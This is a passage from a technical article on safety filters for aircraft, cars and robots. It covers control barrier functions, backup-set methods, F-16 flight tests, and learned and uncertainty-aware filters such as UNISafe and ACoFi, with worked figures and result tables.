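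The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the aircraft's manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn and woke as the aircraft was recovering. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Before the system was introduced, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of such crashes.

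These counts come from the organisations that developed the system, and they exclude the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. Even so, a recovery with an unconscious pilot is hard to attribute to anything but the system. Unlike the Cirrus parachute, Auto GCAS does not depend on pilots recognising their own mistakes. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is now adopting it for two of its jets.

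Auto GCAS works in unusually favourable conditions for a filter. Mountains do not move, engineers know precisely how an F-16 responds to its controls, and pulling up is almost always the right response. But the system still depends on the aircraft's computers. After Taiwan lost an F-16V in January 2026, a former instructor said in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS, which the aircraft did not yet have, could not have acted if the mission computer had failed, because it takes its data from that computer. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force later said a computer failure could have caused the crash. A single fault that both caused a crash and disabled the filter meant to prevent it would be a common-mode failure.

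### Control barrier functions

A switch gives the fallback either no control or full control, so the car in the example goes from gentle acceleration to full braking in one step. A control barrier function lets a filter intervene earlier and by smaller amounts.

The function, written h, assigns a number to every state. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows h to fall, but not faster than a set rate:

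dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant.

If γ is 1 per second, a margin of 35 metres can shrink to no less than 12.9 metres in one second. The smaller h becomes, the more slowly it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the machine stays in the safe set. For h to be a barrier function, every safe state must have at least one available command that satisfies the condition. Many papers replace γh with a more general function α(h), which is zero at h = 0 and increases with h, and some reverse the sign of h so that negative values are safe.

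The car's safety margin can serve as h. If d is its distance from the wall, v its speed and a its strongest braking, then h = d − v²/(2a). The commanded acceleration u, which is negative when the car brakes, changes v, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/a)u.

The car's existing motion gives the first term, and the command gives the second. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

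The filter then selects the permitted command closest to the policy's. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) formulates this as minimising ‖u − κ‖², where u is the filter's command and κ is the policy's, while keeping u within the actuators' limits and satisfying the condition on h. For the car, the filter uses the policy's command or the limit, whichever is lower. The table shows the result at 20 metres per second with γ = 1, when the policy always commands an acceleration of 2 m/s².

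| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted u | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | 6 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

The condition never requires more than 8 m/s² of braking, because the formula for h includes that limit. With γ = 2, the filter would allow acceleration until the car was 35 metres away, and it would then have to brake more sharply.

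When a machine has several actuators, the filter adjusts them together. The condition is usually linear in the commands, so a computer can calculate the adjustment very quickly. Some limits do not fit this form. For example, Hobbs and colleagues used barrier functions for most of the satellites' limits, including distance, speed and pointing away from the Sun, but kept a switch for the limit on total fuel.

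### Why limited actuators make the safe set hard to find

The difficult part is choosing h. *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) calls this the main drawback of the method. Suppose a designer uses the distance to the wall, h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the command, so the filter cannot change that rate by adjusting the command. By the time the distance is small, the brakes may be unable to stop the car.

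Because a car's brakes have limited strength, whether it can stop before hitting a wall depends on its speed as well as its position. A short formula covers this for one car on a straight road. If the car can steer, safety also depends on its heading, the shape of the obstacle and how the tyres divide their grip between turning and braking, and no simple formula covers all of that. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safety on the Fly*, distinguish states where the machine has already failed from those where failure has become inevitable. With limited actuators, the second set is larger, and a barrier function has to exclude all of it.

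Reachability analysis calculates the safe set directly. It divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards from the failures to find every state from which no command sequence can avoid them. The designer must supply a model, the actuator limits and, for a robust result, a bound on disturbances. The method then finds the largest possible safe set, to the accuracy of the grid. However, the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, four variables require 100 million points and eight require 10 quadrillion. Knoedler and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than five variables. Neural networks can approximate the answer for systems with more variables, but someone then has to verify the network.

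At every step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that stays close to the policy's plan, respects all the limits and preferably ends in a state known to be safe. It sends the first command and then searches again, which avoids computing the whole set. This requires a model and enough computing power to solve an optimisation problem many times a second. The computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps the filter looks ahead.

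Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, tested such filters on learned parking policies in simulation. The combined policy proposed four manoeuvres, one for each parking space, and in half of the 100 scenarios a wall blocked the ones it ranked highest. No filter allowed a collision. But when the filter followed only the highest-ranked manoeuvre, the car stopped at the wall and failed to park in all 50 blocked scenarios. With a filter that considered all four manoeuvres together, the car parked in all 50 when the filter predicted two seconds ahead, and in 48 when it predicted one second ahead.

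That filter took about 80 milliseconds per step on a fast desktop computer, leaving little margin within the simulation's 100-millisecond step. It also did not guarantee that a safe plan at one step would leave a safe plan available at the next. Jun and Joa suggest adding a fallback policy or a safe end state to provide that guarantee.

### Simulating the fallback before it is needed

The backup-set method starts from a fallback manoeuvre and a small set of states, called the backup set, in which engineers know that this manoeuvre keeps the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking and the backup set consists of standing still short of the wall. Engineers do not have to map the rest of the safe set in advance. Software checks states as the machine meets them, by simulating the manoeuvre:

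1. Predict the state that the policy's command would produce.
2. From there, simulate the fallback manoeuvre for a fixed time T.
3. Accept the command if the simulated machine stays within every limit and ends in the backup set.
4. Otherwise, carry out the fallback manoeuvre.

The last step is always available, because the filter accepted the previous command only after simulating a safe fallback from the state it would lead to, which is now the current state. Actuator limits cause no special difficulty either, since the simulation uses only commands that the actuators can carry out.

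Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, write the result as a single margin:

h_I(x) = min { h_b(state at time T), the smallest h along the simulated path }.

h measures the distance to the nearest limit, and h_b is positive inside the backup set. If the car is 40 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, the simulated stop takes 2.5 seconds and ends 15 metres from the wall. If T were only 2 seconds, the simulated car would still be moving at 4 metres per second when the simulation ended, and the method would count the state as unsafe, so a T that is too short makes the filter more cautious than necessary.

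The method also ignores any escape other than the chosen manoeuvre. At 20 metres per second, a car 20 metres from a parked motorcycle cannot stop in time. But if it needs to move 2 metres sideways and can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², it can clear the motorcycle after about 16 metres. A filter with braking as its only fallback would have intervened well before this point. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to enlarge the set while the machine runs, as in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026).

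### Flight tests on a modified F-16

Singletary and colleagues flew a filter based on this method on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test control software. To their knowledge, this was the first flight of a filter based on barrier functions on a full-sized aeroplane. They had previously tested the approach on a small four-rotor drone, which stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual boundary.

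Their fallback manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The model had eight variables, including the aircraft's position, height and roll angle, and the usual barrier condition would have required the software to calculate how h_I changes with each of them. This becomes slow for large models, so the researchers blended the two commands instead:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = e^(−β·max{0, h_I}).

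The constant β sets how early the fallback gains influence. Suppose the margin h_I is measured in seconds and β is 0.2 per second. At a margin of 15 seconds, λ is 0.05 and the pilot has almost full control. At 5 seconds λ is 0.37, and at zero it is 1. If the pilot commands a roll towards the boundary at 40 degrees a second and the fallback commands a roll away at 20, the aircraft rolls towards the boundary at about 18 degrees a second when the margin is 5 seconds. When the margin is half a second, it rolls away at about 14.

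Blending can give strange results, since an equal blend of a left turn and a right turn is straight ahead. The guarantee still holds because the fallback has full control at the edge of the safe set. However, the guarantee applies to the real aircraft only as far as the model describes that aircraft.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. The pilot tried to break the limits, separately and in combination.

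| Limit | Permitted range | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor (lift divided by weight) | 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed in range, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | The aircraft stayed in range but oscillated mildly near the limits |
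| Geofence | One side of a virtual boundary | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |

In one combined test, the pilot turned hard towards the geofence with the nose down. The filter kept the aircraft from crossing the geofence, let the pilot pull up from the altitude floor and limited the commanded load to 4 g. Another combined test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break the limits.

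The overshoots are weak evidence about the backup-set method, because the software enforced the load limit without it, by clipping the commanded load to the permitted range. In the model, the aircraft's load approaches the commanded load smoothly and never passes it, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest clipping the command slightly inside the limit or using a better actuator model. The oscillations came from λ rising and falling as the pilot pushed against the limit. A steeper blend would reduce them but leave the pilot with less control. The filter also intervened rather far from the altitude floor.

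The flights are good evidence that a filter can run on a fast aircraft and hold these limits against a pilot determined to break them. They are weaker evidence about learned policies, because a network may issue abrupt or erratic commands that a human pilot would not. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62, flown by AI software, used infrared data to guide itself into position against another jet, but this does not show how the filter would cope with an AI pilot. Independent tests would be useful, because the lead author runs a company that develops safety software for robots.

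The tests did not include a stall limit. The model set the angle of attack to zero and did not calculate changes in airspeed, so the software could not detect an approaching stall. A filter can therefore enforce all its limits while the aircraft moves closer to one it lacks. In one test the aircraft banked to 75 degrees. To hold its height in such a bank, an aircraft needs lift of 3.9 times its weight, which almost doubles its stalling speed. The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The researchers list limits on angle of attack as future work.

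### When the model is out of date

A model can be wrong because it omits a variable or because it uses a value that is no longer correct. If the brakes acted after half a second and then slowed the vehicle at 6 m/s², the vehicle that sees 30 metres ahead could just stop in that distance from 16.2 metres per second. A filter that assumes these values therefore lets the policy drive at that speed.

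On the surface where the tyres allow only 2 m/s², the filter commands full braking as soon as an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead. The vehicle still hits it at 13.2 metres per second, the same speed as in the earlier calculation without a filter, with two-thirds of its kinetic energy left. The policy did nothing unusual, and the filter calculated correctly. A Simplex switch, a barrier function and a predictive filter would all permit the same speed if they used the same braking figure. False sensor readings have a similar effect, as the airliner accidents showed.

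Even when a filter brakes gradually, the weak grip can become apparent too late for the vehicle to stop. Suppose the vehicle detects a wall from far away and its brakes act without delay. With γ = 1 and an assumed braking deceleration of 6 m/s², the barrier function first requires braking 38 metres from the wall. It requires more than 2 m/s² only at about 31 metres, and until then the vehicle slows exactly as the model predicts. When the discrepancy appears, the vehicle needs about 62 metres to stop.

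### Allowing for errors in the model

A robust filter allows for model error up to a stated limit and accepts a command only if the machine would stay safe under any error within that limit. Engineers often represent the error as a disturbance, an extra push of limited strength that could act in any direction at any time. If a drone's real acceleration may differ from the model's by up to 0.5 m/s², its position after a three-second fallback manoeuvre may differ by up to ½ × 0.5 × 3², or 2.25 metres. After one second the difference is at most 25 centimetres, so a quick fallback needs much less extra margin than a slow one.

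Knoedler and colleagues built a filter of this kind that runs while the machine operates. It simulates a chosen safe policy many times from the current state, each time with a different random sequence of disturbances within the bound, and uses the worst result as its barrier function. On a real quadcopter with an imperfect model, it outperformed the same filter without simulated disturbances, and the researchers say the added robustness was key to preventing collisions. An operator can also change the bound without retraining anything, for example before flying in wind, whereas a learned barrier function usually has to be retrained when the assumptions change.

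The practical version only approximates the guarantee because the random samples may miss the worst case. It also needs to simulate far enough ahead to include the most dangerous moment. The filter has to calculate how the worst point on the path would shift if the speed changed slightly. Knoedler and colleagues found large errors when they took that point only from the simulated time steps. Fitting a smooth curve between the steps made the errors much smaller.

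Like worst-case sizing, a robust filter restricts the vehicle in all conditions and can still fail when conditions are worse than it allows for. A filter that must allow for braking as weak as 2 m/s² limits the vehicle to 10 metres per second everywhere, and even that is too fast on ice.

A vehicle can recover some speed by estimating the uncertain quantity while driving. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) runs the backup simulation with estimated parameters and tightens the limits according to a guaranteed bound on each estimate's error. If the vehicle estimates its braking at 5 m/s², with an error of at most 1 m/s², it can plan on 4 m/s² and drive at 13.6 m/s. If later measurements reduce the maximum error to 0.3 m/s², it can drive at 14.6 m/s. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) instead addresses errors in the machine's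 estimate of its own state.

Grip is hard to estimate in normal driving. Braking gently at 1 m/s² shows that the road allows at least that much deceleration, but not whether it allows 2 m/s² or 6 m/s². To find out, the vehicle has to brake hard enough for the tyres to approach their limit. Even then, the measurement applies to road the vehicle has already crossed, and the road ahead may be icy.

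## Learned safety filters, and how they compare with built-in limits

A filter based on equations of motion needs a formula for the hazard and a measurement of the machine's state. These are available for a car approaching a wall, but not for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. Whether the sweets slide out depends on how the bag folds, how full it is and where the gripper holds it, and the robot has only camera images from which to judge these.

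Spilling, toppling and some other hazards have no simple equation, but people can recognise them easily. Engineers can therefore build a filter for these hazards by labelling examples of failure and training a network to estimate how close the robot is to one. However, the filter then depends on training data, as the policy does, so unfamiliar conditions can mislead both.

### How a latent safety filter works

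Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied reachability analysis to camera images. They call the result a latent safety filter, after the latent state, which is a compressed description of an image as a list of numbers. Building one takes four steps:

1. Learn to predict. Engineers record images and commands, including some failures. An encoder network turns each image into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the next latent state z′ from z and a command. Together, the two networks form a world model.
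2. Label failures. From labelled images, another network learns a score ℓ(z) that is positive when nothing has spilled and negative when something has.
3. Learn a safety value V(z), which estimates how safe the robot can remain from this state onwards.
4. Override. If the policy's command would lead to a state whose value is too low, the filter sends the safest available command instead.

The safety value satisfies

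V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) }, where the maximum is over all available commands.

A state's value is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on. Suppose nothing has spilled and the score is 0.8. Lifting the bag slowly leads to a state with a value of 0.5, and yanking it upwards leads to one with a value of −0.3. The sweets are still in the bag in both cases, but after the yank no command can keep them there. The current value is 0.5, the smaller of the current score and the value after the slow lift. If the policy commands the yank, the filter replaces it with the slow lift.

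In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, the latent state had 544 numbers. Even a grid with only two values for each number would need more than 10¹⁶³ points, so they trained a network to approximate V by trial and error. The trials took place inside the world model's predictions, so the robot did not have to spill thousands of bags.

Their learned monitor scored 0.984 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The filter reduced failures by 63.6 percent compared with an imitation-trained policy alone. In a demonstration on a real arm, a person could grasp, move and pull on an open bag of Skittles while the filter corrected motions that would have caused a spill. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds not in its training data.

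Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calculated value would give an assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the failure labels. Someone also has to think of each failure before labeling it. For the household robot that stores bleach in a drinks bottle, the filter would need examples of this mistake labeled as failures, or it might treat the mistake as ordinary pouring.

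### Fewer drops by a robot hand

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of these tests on real hardware. A robot hand with 16 joints had to turn and shift a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb or a rubber duck into one position after another without dropping it. A drop is easy to define, as the object being more than 30 centimetres from the base of the hand, but hard to predict because it depends on how the object slips between the fingers. The learned filter adds a correction to each of the policy's commands, and the operator can adjust the correction's weight.

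The tests covered 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours of running time. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. If the runs with and without the filter were equally long and drops were independent, a filter with no effect would produce a split in drops at least this uneven about once in 85 experiments. With a single depth camera on the wrist, the filter cut drops from 88 to 46.

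The hand dropped objects 16 times with motion capture and no filter, but 46 times with the wrist camera and the filter. Better object tracking was therefore associated with a larger reduction in drops than the filter was. The comparison is not exact, because the two setups used different versions of the policy.

Chuang and colleagues trained a separate policy and filter for each object, and their main tests used the same four objects. They also varied friction, mass and sensor noise widely in the training simulation. Their results are good evidence that a learned filter can work outside simulation in conditions its designers prepared for, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar objects.

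### When the filter is also outside its training data

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a world model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action will end safely. A simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the training data contain no run in which it enters the rectangle. When the researchers use the model to predict such a run, the predicted car suddenly jumps out of the rectangle to a safe place. A filter that uses this prediction lets the car drive into the rectangle.

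Searching for the safest command can make the model's prediction errors worse. The filter selects the command with the best predicted outcome, which may be the one whose outcome the model overestimates most. It can therefore replace a mediocre command with a dangerous one.

Learned filters transfer to some new conditions. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter on four two-armed robots at a time and tested it on a fifth in simulation, where it reduced collisions. They gave the filter a description of each robot's links and joints, so it had information about what had changed, whereas a camera-based filter has no such information about ice.

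Castañeda and colleagues took an earlier approach in 2023 with their in-distribution barrier functions, which keep the machine near its data. A designer can use this idea without recording any failures, which helps when failures are expensive. But a filter based only on familiarity would allow familiar situations that are dangerous, like the car that follows a lorry too closely, and avoid unfamiliar ones that are harmless, like the square covered in coloured paper.

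### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues combine the two ideas in a method called UNISafe. Its filter avoids both labelled failures and commands whose outcomes the world model cannot predict reliably.

One way to measure reliability is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and compare their predictions. Each network predicts a range of outcomes. The measure is the spread (entropy) of all the predictions combined, minus the average spread of the individual predictions. Suppose five networks predict how far a block will slide. If they all predict 2 centimetres, give or take 1, the combined range is no wider than each separate range, so the measure is zero. The networks agree on how noisy the outcome is. If they predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres, each within a millimetre, the measure is large, which suggests that the data was not enough to determine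 the answer.

The filter uses this disagreement, u, to adjust the score:

adjusted score = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ sets the scale. If ℓ is 0.6, ε is 1, u is 1.4 and κ is 1, the adjusted score is −0.4, and the state counts as a failure even though nothing has gone wrong. The value V accounts for these states, so the robot starts to turn away before reaching them.

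Conformal prediction sets ε from recorded runs that the networks have not trained on. These runs are all familiar, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar situations the filter will miss.

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car. They trained it on 1,000 runs in which the car never entered the dangerous zone. The filter still correctly identified 95 percent of the unsafe states and 93 percent of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it caught only 43 percent of the unsafe states. A detector that measured how unusual the predicted state looked, without using the command, caught 56 percent. As with the purple rectangle, a world model can produce a normal-looking prediction from a strange situation.

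In a harder simulation, a robot arm used cameras to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter protected the same policy in 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Timed out | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter with labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Latent filter trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
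| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe with a measure that also counts noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

The version trained only on successful runs treats everything unlike a success as a possible failure, much as a filter that stays near its data would. UNISafe's failure rate was eight percentage points lower than that version's, but its timeout rate was seven points higher. That trade is worthwhile if toppling a stack does serious harm and giving up does not. UNISafe overrode more than a third of all steps and still failed in a fifth of the runs. The last row shows why it matters to separate disagreement from noise. Counting both made the filter slightly safer but caused a timeout in more than a quarter of the runs.

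Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. UNISafe reduced collapses more than the plain latent filter did. The method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear. It addresses gaps in what the world model has learned, but it doesn't guarantee safety under glare or a sudden change in friction. If an icy road looks dry, all the networks can make the same wrong prediction.

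### Margins and thresholds that adjust during operation

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) keeps the equation for the hazard and uses learning only to estimate the machine's state from its sensors. A barrier function then checks each command with an allowance for errors in that estimate, and the allowance grows when a sensor reading looks unfamiliar. The method does not require the true state during operation or advance knowledge of how conditions will change.

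For example, the car from earlier needs 25 metres to stop. If a network estimates the distance to a wall as 27 metres and may be wrong by half a metre, the margin is 1.5 metres. If the image is unfamiliar and the allowance for error rises to 4 metres, the margin becomes −2 metres, so the filter should already have the car braking. Yun and Azizan report that the method kept a model racing car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera safe in simulation. The method protects against bad sensing only if the reading is flagged as unfamiliar, and it does not correct a wrong figure for the brakes.

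In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) instead adjust the threshold at which a learned filter takes over. They criticise UNISafe for sometimes keeping the machine out of unfamiliar but harmless places. Their filter, ACoFi, compares each predicted safety value with a new estimate made after the next observation. If recent predictions were too optimistic, it subtracts a larger amount from the next prediction before deciding whether to accept the policy's command.

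An error allowance controls the size of this correction, with a smaller allowance giving a larger correction. After each step it changes to

new allowance = old allowance + λ × (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 if the last prediction was too optimistic even after the correction, and 0 otherwise. In one experiment the target was 0.2 and λ was 0.05. Each error therefore lowered the allowance by 0.04 and each correct prediction raised it by 0.01. Five errors in a row use up an allowance of 0.2, and the filter then gives control to its learned safe policy.

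This rule guarantees the long-run average error rate, but not the outcome of any particular step. If the allowance starts at 0.2, the average error rate after T steps can differ from the target by at most 17/T, so it could be as high as 37 percent after 100 steps and just under 22 percent after 1,000. The guarantee is useful for a robot that can survive many small errors, but not for one that is about to fall down a staircase.

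Huriot and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. They ran each version 25 times for 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 40% target error rate | 44 | 416 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, 10% target error rate | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

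At the 40 percent setting, ACoFi reached slightly more goals than the fixed threshold and had less than a third as many unsafe steps. But every filter in the table cut the number of goals reached by more than three-quarters. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a filter built on a poor estimate of safety can prevent the controller from reaching most of its goals.

"Unsafe" in this table means that the learned value was negative; the car may not have hit anything. ACoFi also takes its feedback from that value. If a network rates an obstacle as harmless both before and after a step, the two estimates match and the step counts as a correct prediction. This raises the allowance and tends to make the filter less cautious.

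### A filter that checks three parts of a task

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) presents a filter for robot arms that grasp objects. The filter scores each state and command by whether the object is visible to the camera, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. It does not use a world model to predict the next state. A network changes the weights of these scores during the task because the gripper inevitably hides the object as it closes.

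Ahmed and Begum test where a policy fails in a realistic 3D copy of the scene, so that failures don't damage a robot. Building the copy from 100 photographs takes about 20 minutes. They run the policy about 500 times per task, moving objects by up to 5 centimetres or turning them by up to 30 degrees, and adding noise to the policy's commands. About 40 percent of the runs fail. A network learns from these runs to predict the lowest score that each command is likely to lead to. When the predicted score is too low, the filter shifts the command in the direction that raises the score fastest.

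In validation, the learned value ranked a safe case above an unsafe one 99.3 percent of the time. In tests on a real arm, policies that had failed when conditions changed mid-run succeeded consistently once the filter was added. The assurance covers only the same 5-centimetre and 30-degree ranges, and only light that leaves the object visible. Ahmed and Begum call the assurance empirical because they have no model of the robot's motion from which to prove that a correction will work.

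The resemblance score comes from the policy's own image encoder, so an image that misleads the encoder could produce both a wrong command and a reassuring score. The other two scores rely more on depth measurements and a separate network that outlines the object. If that network fails completely, the grasp score drops to zero and the filter becomes more cautious, which is a useful design choice.

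### Crashes without a warning

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, preprint, November 2026) reports a less encouraging result for a policy that flies a four-rotor drone through simulated forests. An encoder compresses each camera frame, and five small networks predict the compressed frame a tenth of a second ahead. As their disagreement rises above its usual range, the drone slows to as little as half the commanded speed. If the disagreement passes a critical level, the drone brakes and hovers.

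Lee traced 36 flights that had this fallback but no other active protection besides a limited braking check. Of these, 27 ended in a crash, and the fallback was not active in the last second before any of them. Even if the crashes were independent, zero out of 27 is consistent with the fallback being active in the last second before up to about 10 percent of such crashes. The 27 crashes also exclude any flight that the fallback saved, but there were at most nine of those.

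One possible reason is that all five networks receive the same compressed frame. The encoder reduces each frame from 81,920 numbers to 256, so many different images must end up with nearly the same description. If a foggy scene gets the description of an open clearing, all five networks receive a familiar input and predict an open clearing. Adding more networks cannot restore the information the encoder discarded. The networks in UNISafe also share one encoder, so they have the same weakness.

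Lee names this as a limitation of the design but did not measure whether it caused the crashes. The flights took place in ordinary simulated forests without fog, wind or strange lighting, so the crashes may have had another cause. On recorded flights by an expert controller, swapping the camera image changed the policy's command by only about 0.02 metres per second, while swapping the record of its previous command changed it by 0.96, so the policy was mostly repeating its previous command. The five networks' disagreement measures how hard the next frame is to predict, and a collision can be quite predictable. The networks may have correctly predicted that a tree trunk was getting closer, in which case their predictions would have agreed.

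A simpler filter with no learned parts helped the same policy much more. It stores the depth camera's measurements for 15 seconds, limits motion towards obstacles and slows the drone when it moves in a direction outside the camera's view. If the drone gets too close to something, the filter backs it out along the path it came by. Over 180 missions, crashes fell from 72.2 to 22.2 percent and successes rose from 21.1 to 52.2 percent, but timeouts increased from 2.8 to 23.3 percent.

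Lee had revised this filter after trying it on 36 of those missions, but the success rate on the other 144 was almost the same. The study shows that an uncertainty estimate can repeatedly fail to warn of crashes, many of which a filter using direct distance measurements prevents. However, the study has a single author, included no real flights, and tested only one kind of uncertainty estimate, so it does not show that such estimates never work.

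### How false alarms add up

False alarms limit how sensitive designers can make a detector. Suppose a detector checks for unfamiliar conditions ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it averages 3.6 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous unfamiliar event happens once in 1,000 hours, then even a detector that never misses one gives 3,600 false alarms for every real event.

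To have one false alarm per real event, the detector could raise a false alarm only once in 36 million normal checks. Conformal prediction would need about that many normal checks, or 1,000 hours of recordings, to set a threshold that strict. In practice it would need more, because readings a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and do not count as independent evidence. Lee ran into this problem and instead set the drone's threshold from the highest disagreement in each flight. That threshold allowed about three false alarms an hour, similar to the rate in this example, yet the fallback was inactive before all 27 crashes.

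False alarms also come in bursts, because neighbouring readings are similar. If a typical burst lasts for ten checks, 3.6 false alarms an hour amount to about one burst every three hours, which is still 360 bursts for each real event. Requiring several alarms in a row removes isolated errors but not bursts, and it delays the response to real danger. Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of false alarm but also misses more real events, as the tests with the simulated car showed.

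How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. A warehouse robot can slow down slightly every 20 minutes without much loss, but a car that makes an emergency stop that often on a motorway creates a new hazard, and its operator will probably switch the detector off.

### Comparing built-in limits, model-based filters and learned filters

The table uses the three kinds of unfamiliar condition introduced at the start, with ice, glare and a flooded road as examples. A "model-based filter" is a filter that uses equations of motion.

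| | Built-in limit | Model-based filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must know | A bound on the worst conditions, such as the weakest grip | The equations of motion, the state and the largest likely errors | Examples of failures or normal operation, and of what commands lead to |
| Changed physics (ice) | Works while the bound holds | Works if the model allows for the weaker grip | Works if training covered it, or if the filter can adapt in time |
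| Changed sensing (glare) | Works if the limit needs no sensor | Works if it uses a sensor that glare does not affect | Often fails if it uses the affected camera, unless it detects the change |
| New situation (flooded road) | Reduces some kinds of harm but does not avoid the water | Works if the hazard is among its limits and it can measure it | Works if the scene resembles a labelled failure or registers as unfamiliar |
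| Cost in performance | Constant, even when conditions are good | Mostly near the boundary, plus any allowance for errors | Near the estimated boundary and in harmless unfamiliar situations |
| Failing together with the policy | Unlikely if the limit is mechanical | Possible if they share a sensor, computer or wrong assumption | Likely if they share an encoder, camera or training data |

A built-in limit works best when one physical bound guards against the worst harm and the task can still be done within that bound. For example, the slow delivery robot can stop in time on asphalt or ice without telling them apart. However, a speed limit cannot keep a slow, gentle robot from tipping over a vase.

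Model-based filters work best where engineers know the physics well and can measure the hazard directly. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system meets both conditions, and it still leaves pilots free to fly low and fast.

Learned filters work best when the hazard is easy to recognise but hard to define, and conditions resemble the training data. Engineers also need an easy way to collect examples of failure, and the occasional failure must be tolerable. The robot hand meets most of these conditions, and its filter prevented three-quarters of the drops while reducing the share of goals reached by less than four percentage points. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on the object, since four drops in a test are tolerable for a rubber duck but not for a container of acid.

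The choice therefore depends partly on whether an unfamiliar condition changes anything the machine can measure in time. Clear ice may change no measurement until the wheels slip, so a filter has little data to act on, while a low speed limit still helps. A bag changes visibly before it spills, but no practical limit on speed or force would prevent every spill.

Designers can also use both. In the robot hand, Chuang and colleagues used a learned filter and a simple clipping step in the software beneath the learned networks. The clipping step keeps each joint's target from moving faster than 1.8 radians a second, whatever the policy commands. They found this limit essential to keep the hand from moving too fast.

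## Choosing what the machine does when its margin is used up

A filter that rejects a command has to send another one in its place. Most of the examples so far have used full braking, which works for a car approaching a wall on an empty road. Elsewhere, stopping can be dangerous or impossible. Designers have to choose a fallback that suits the machine and its surroundings, and make sure the machine can still carry it out when the margin is used up.

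### The minimal risk condition

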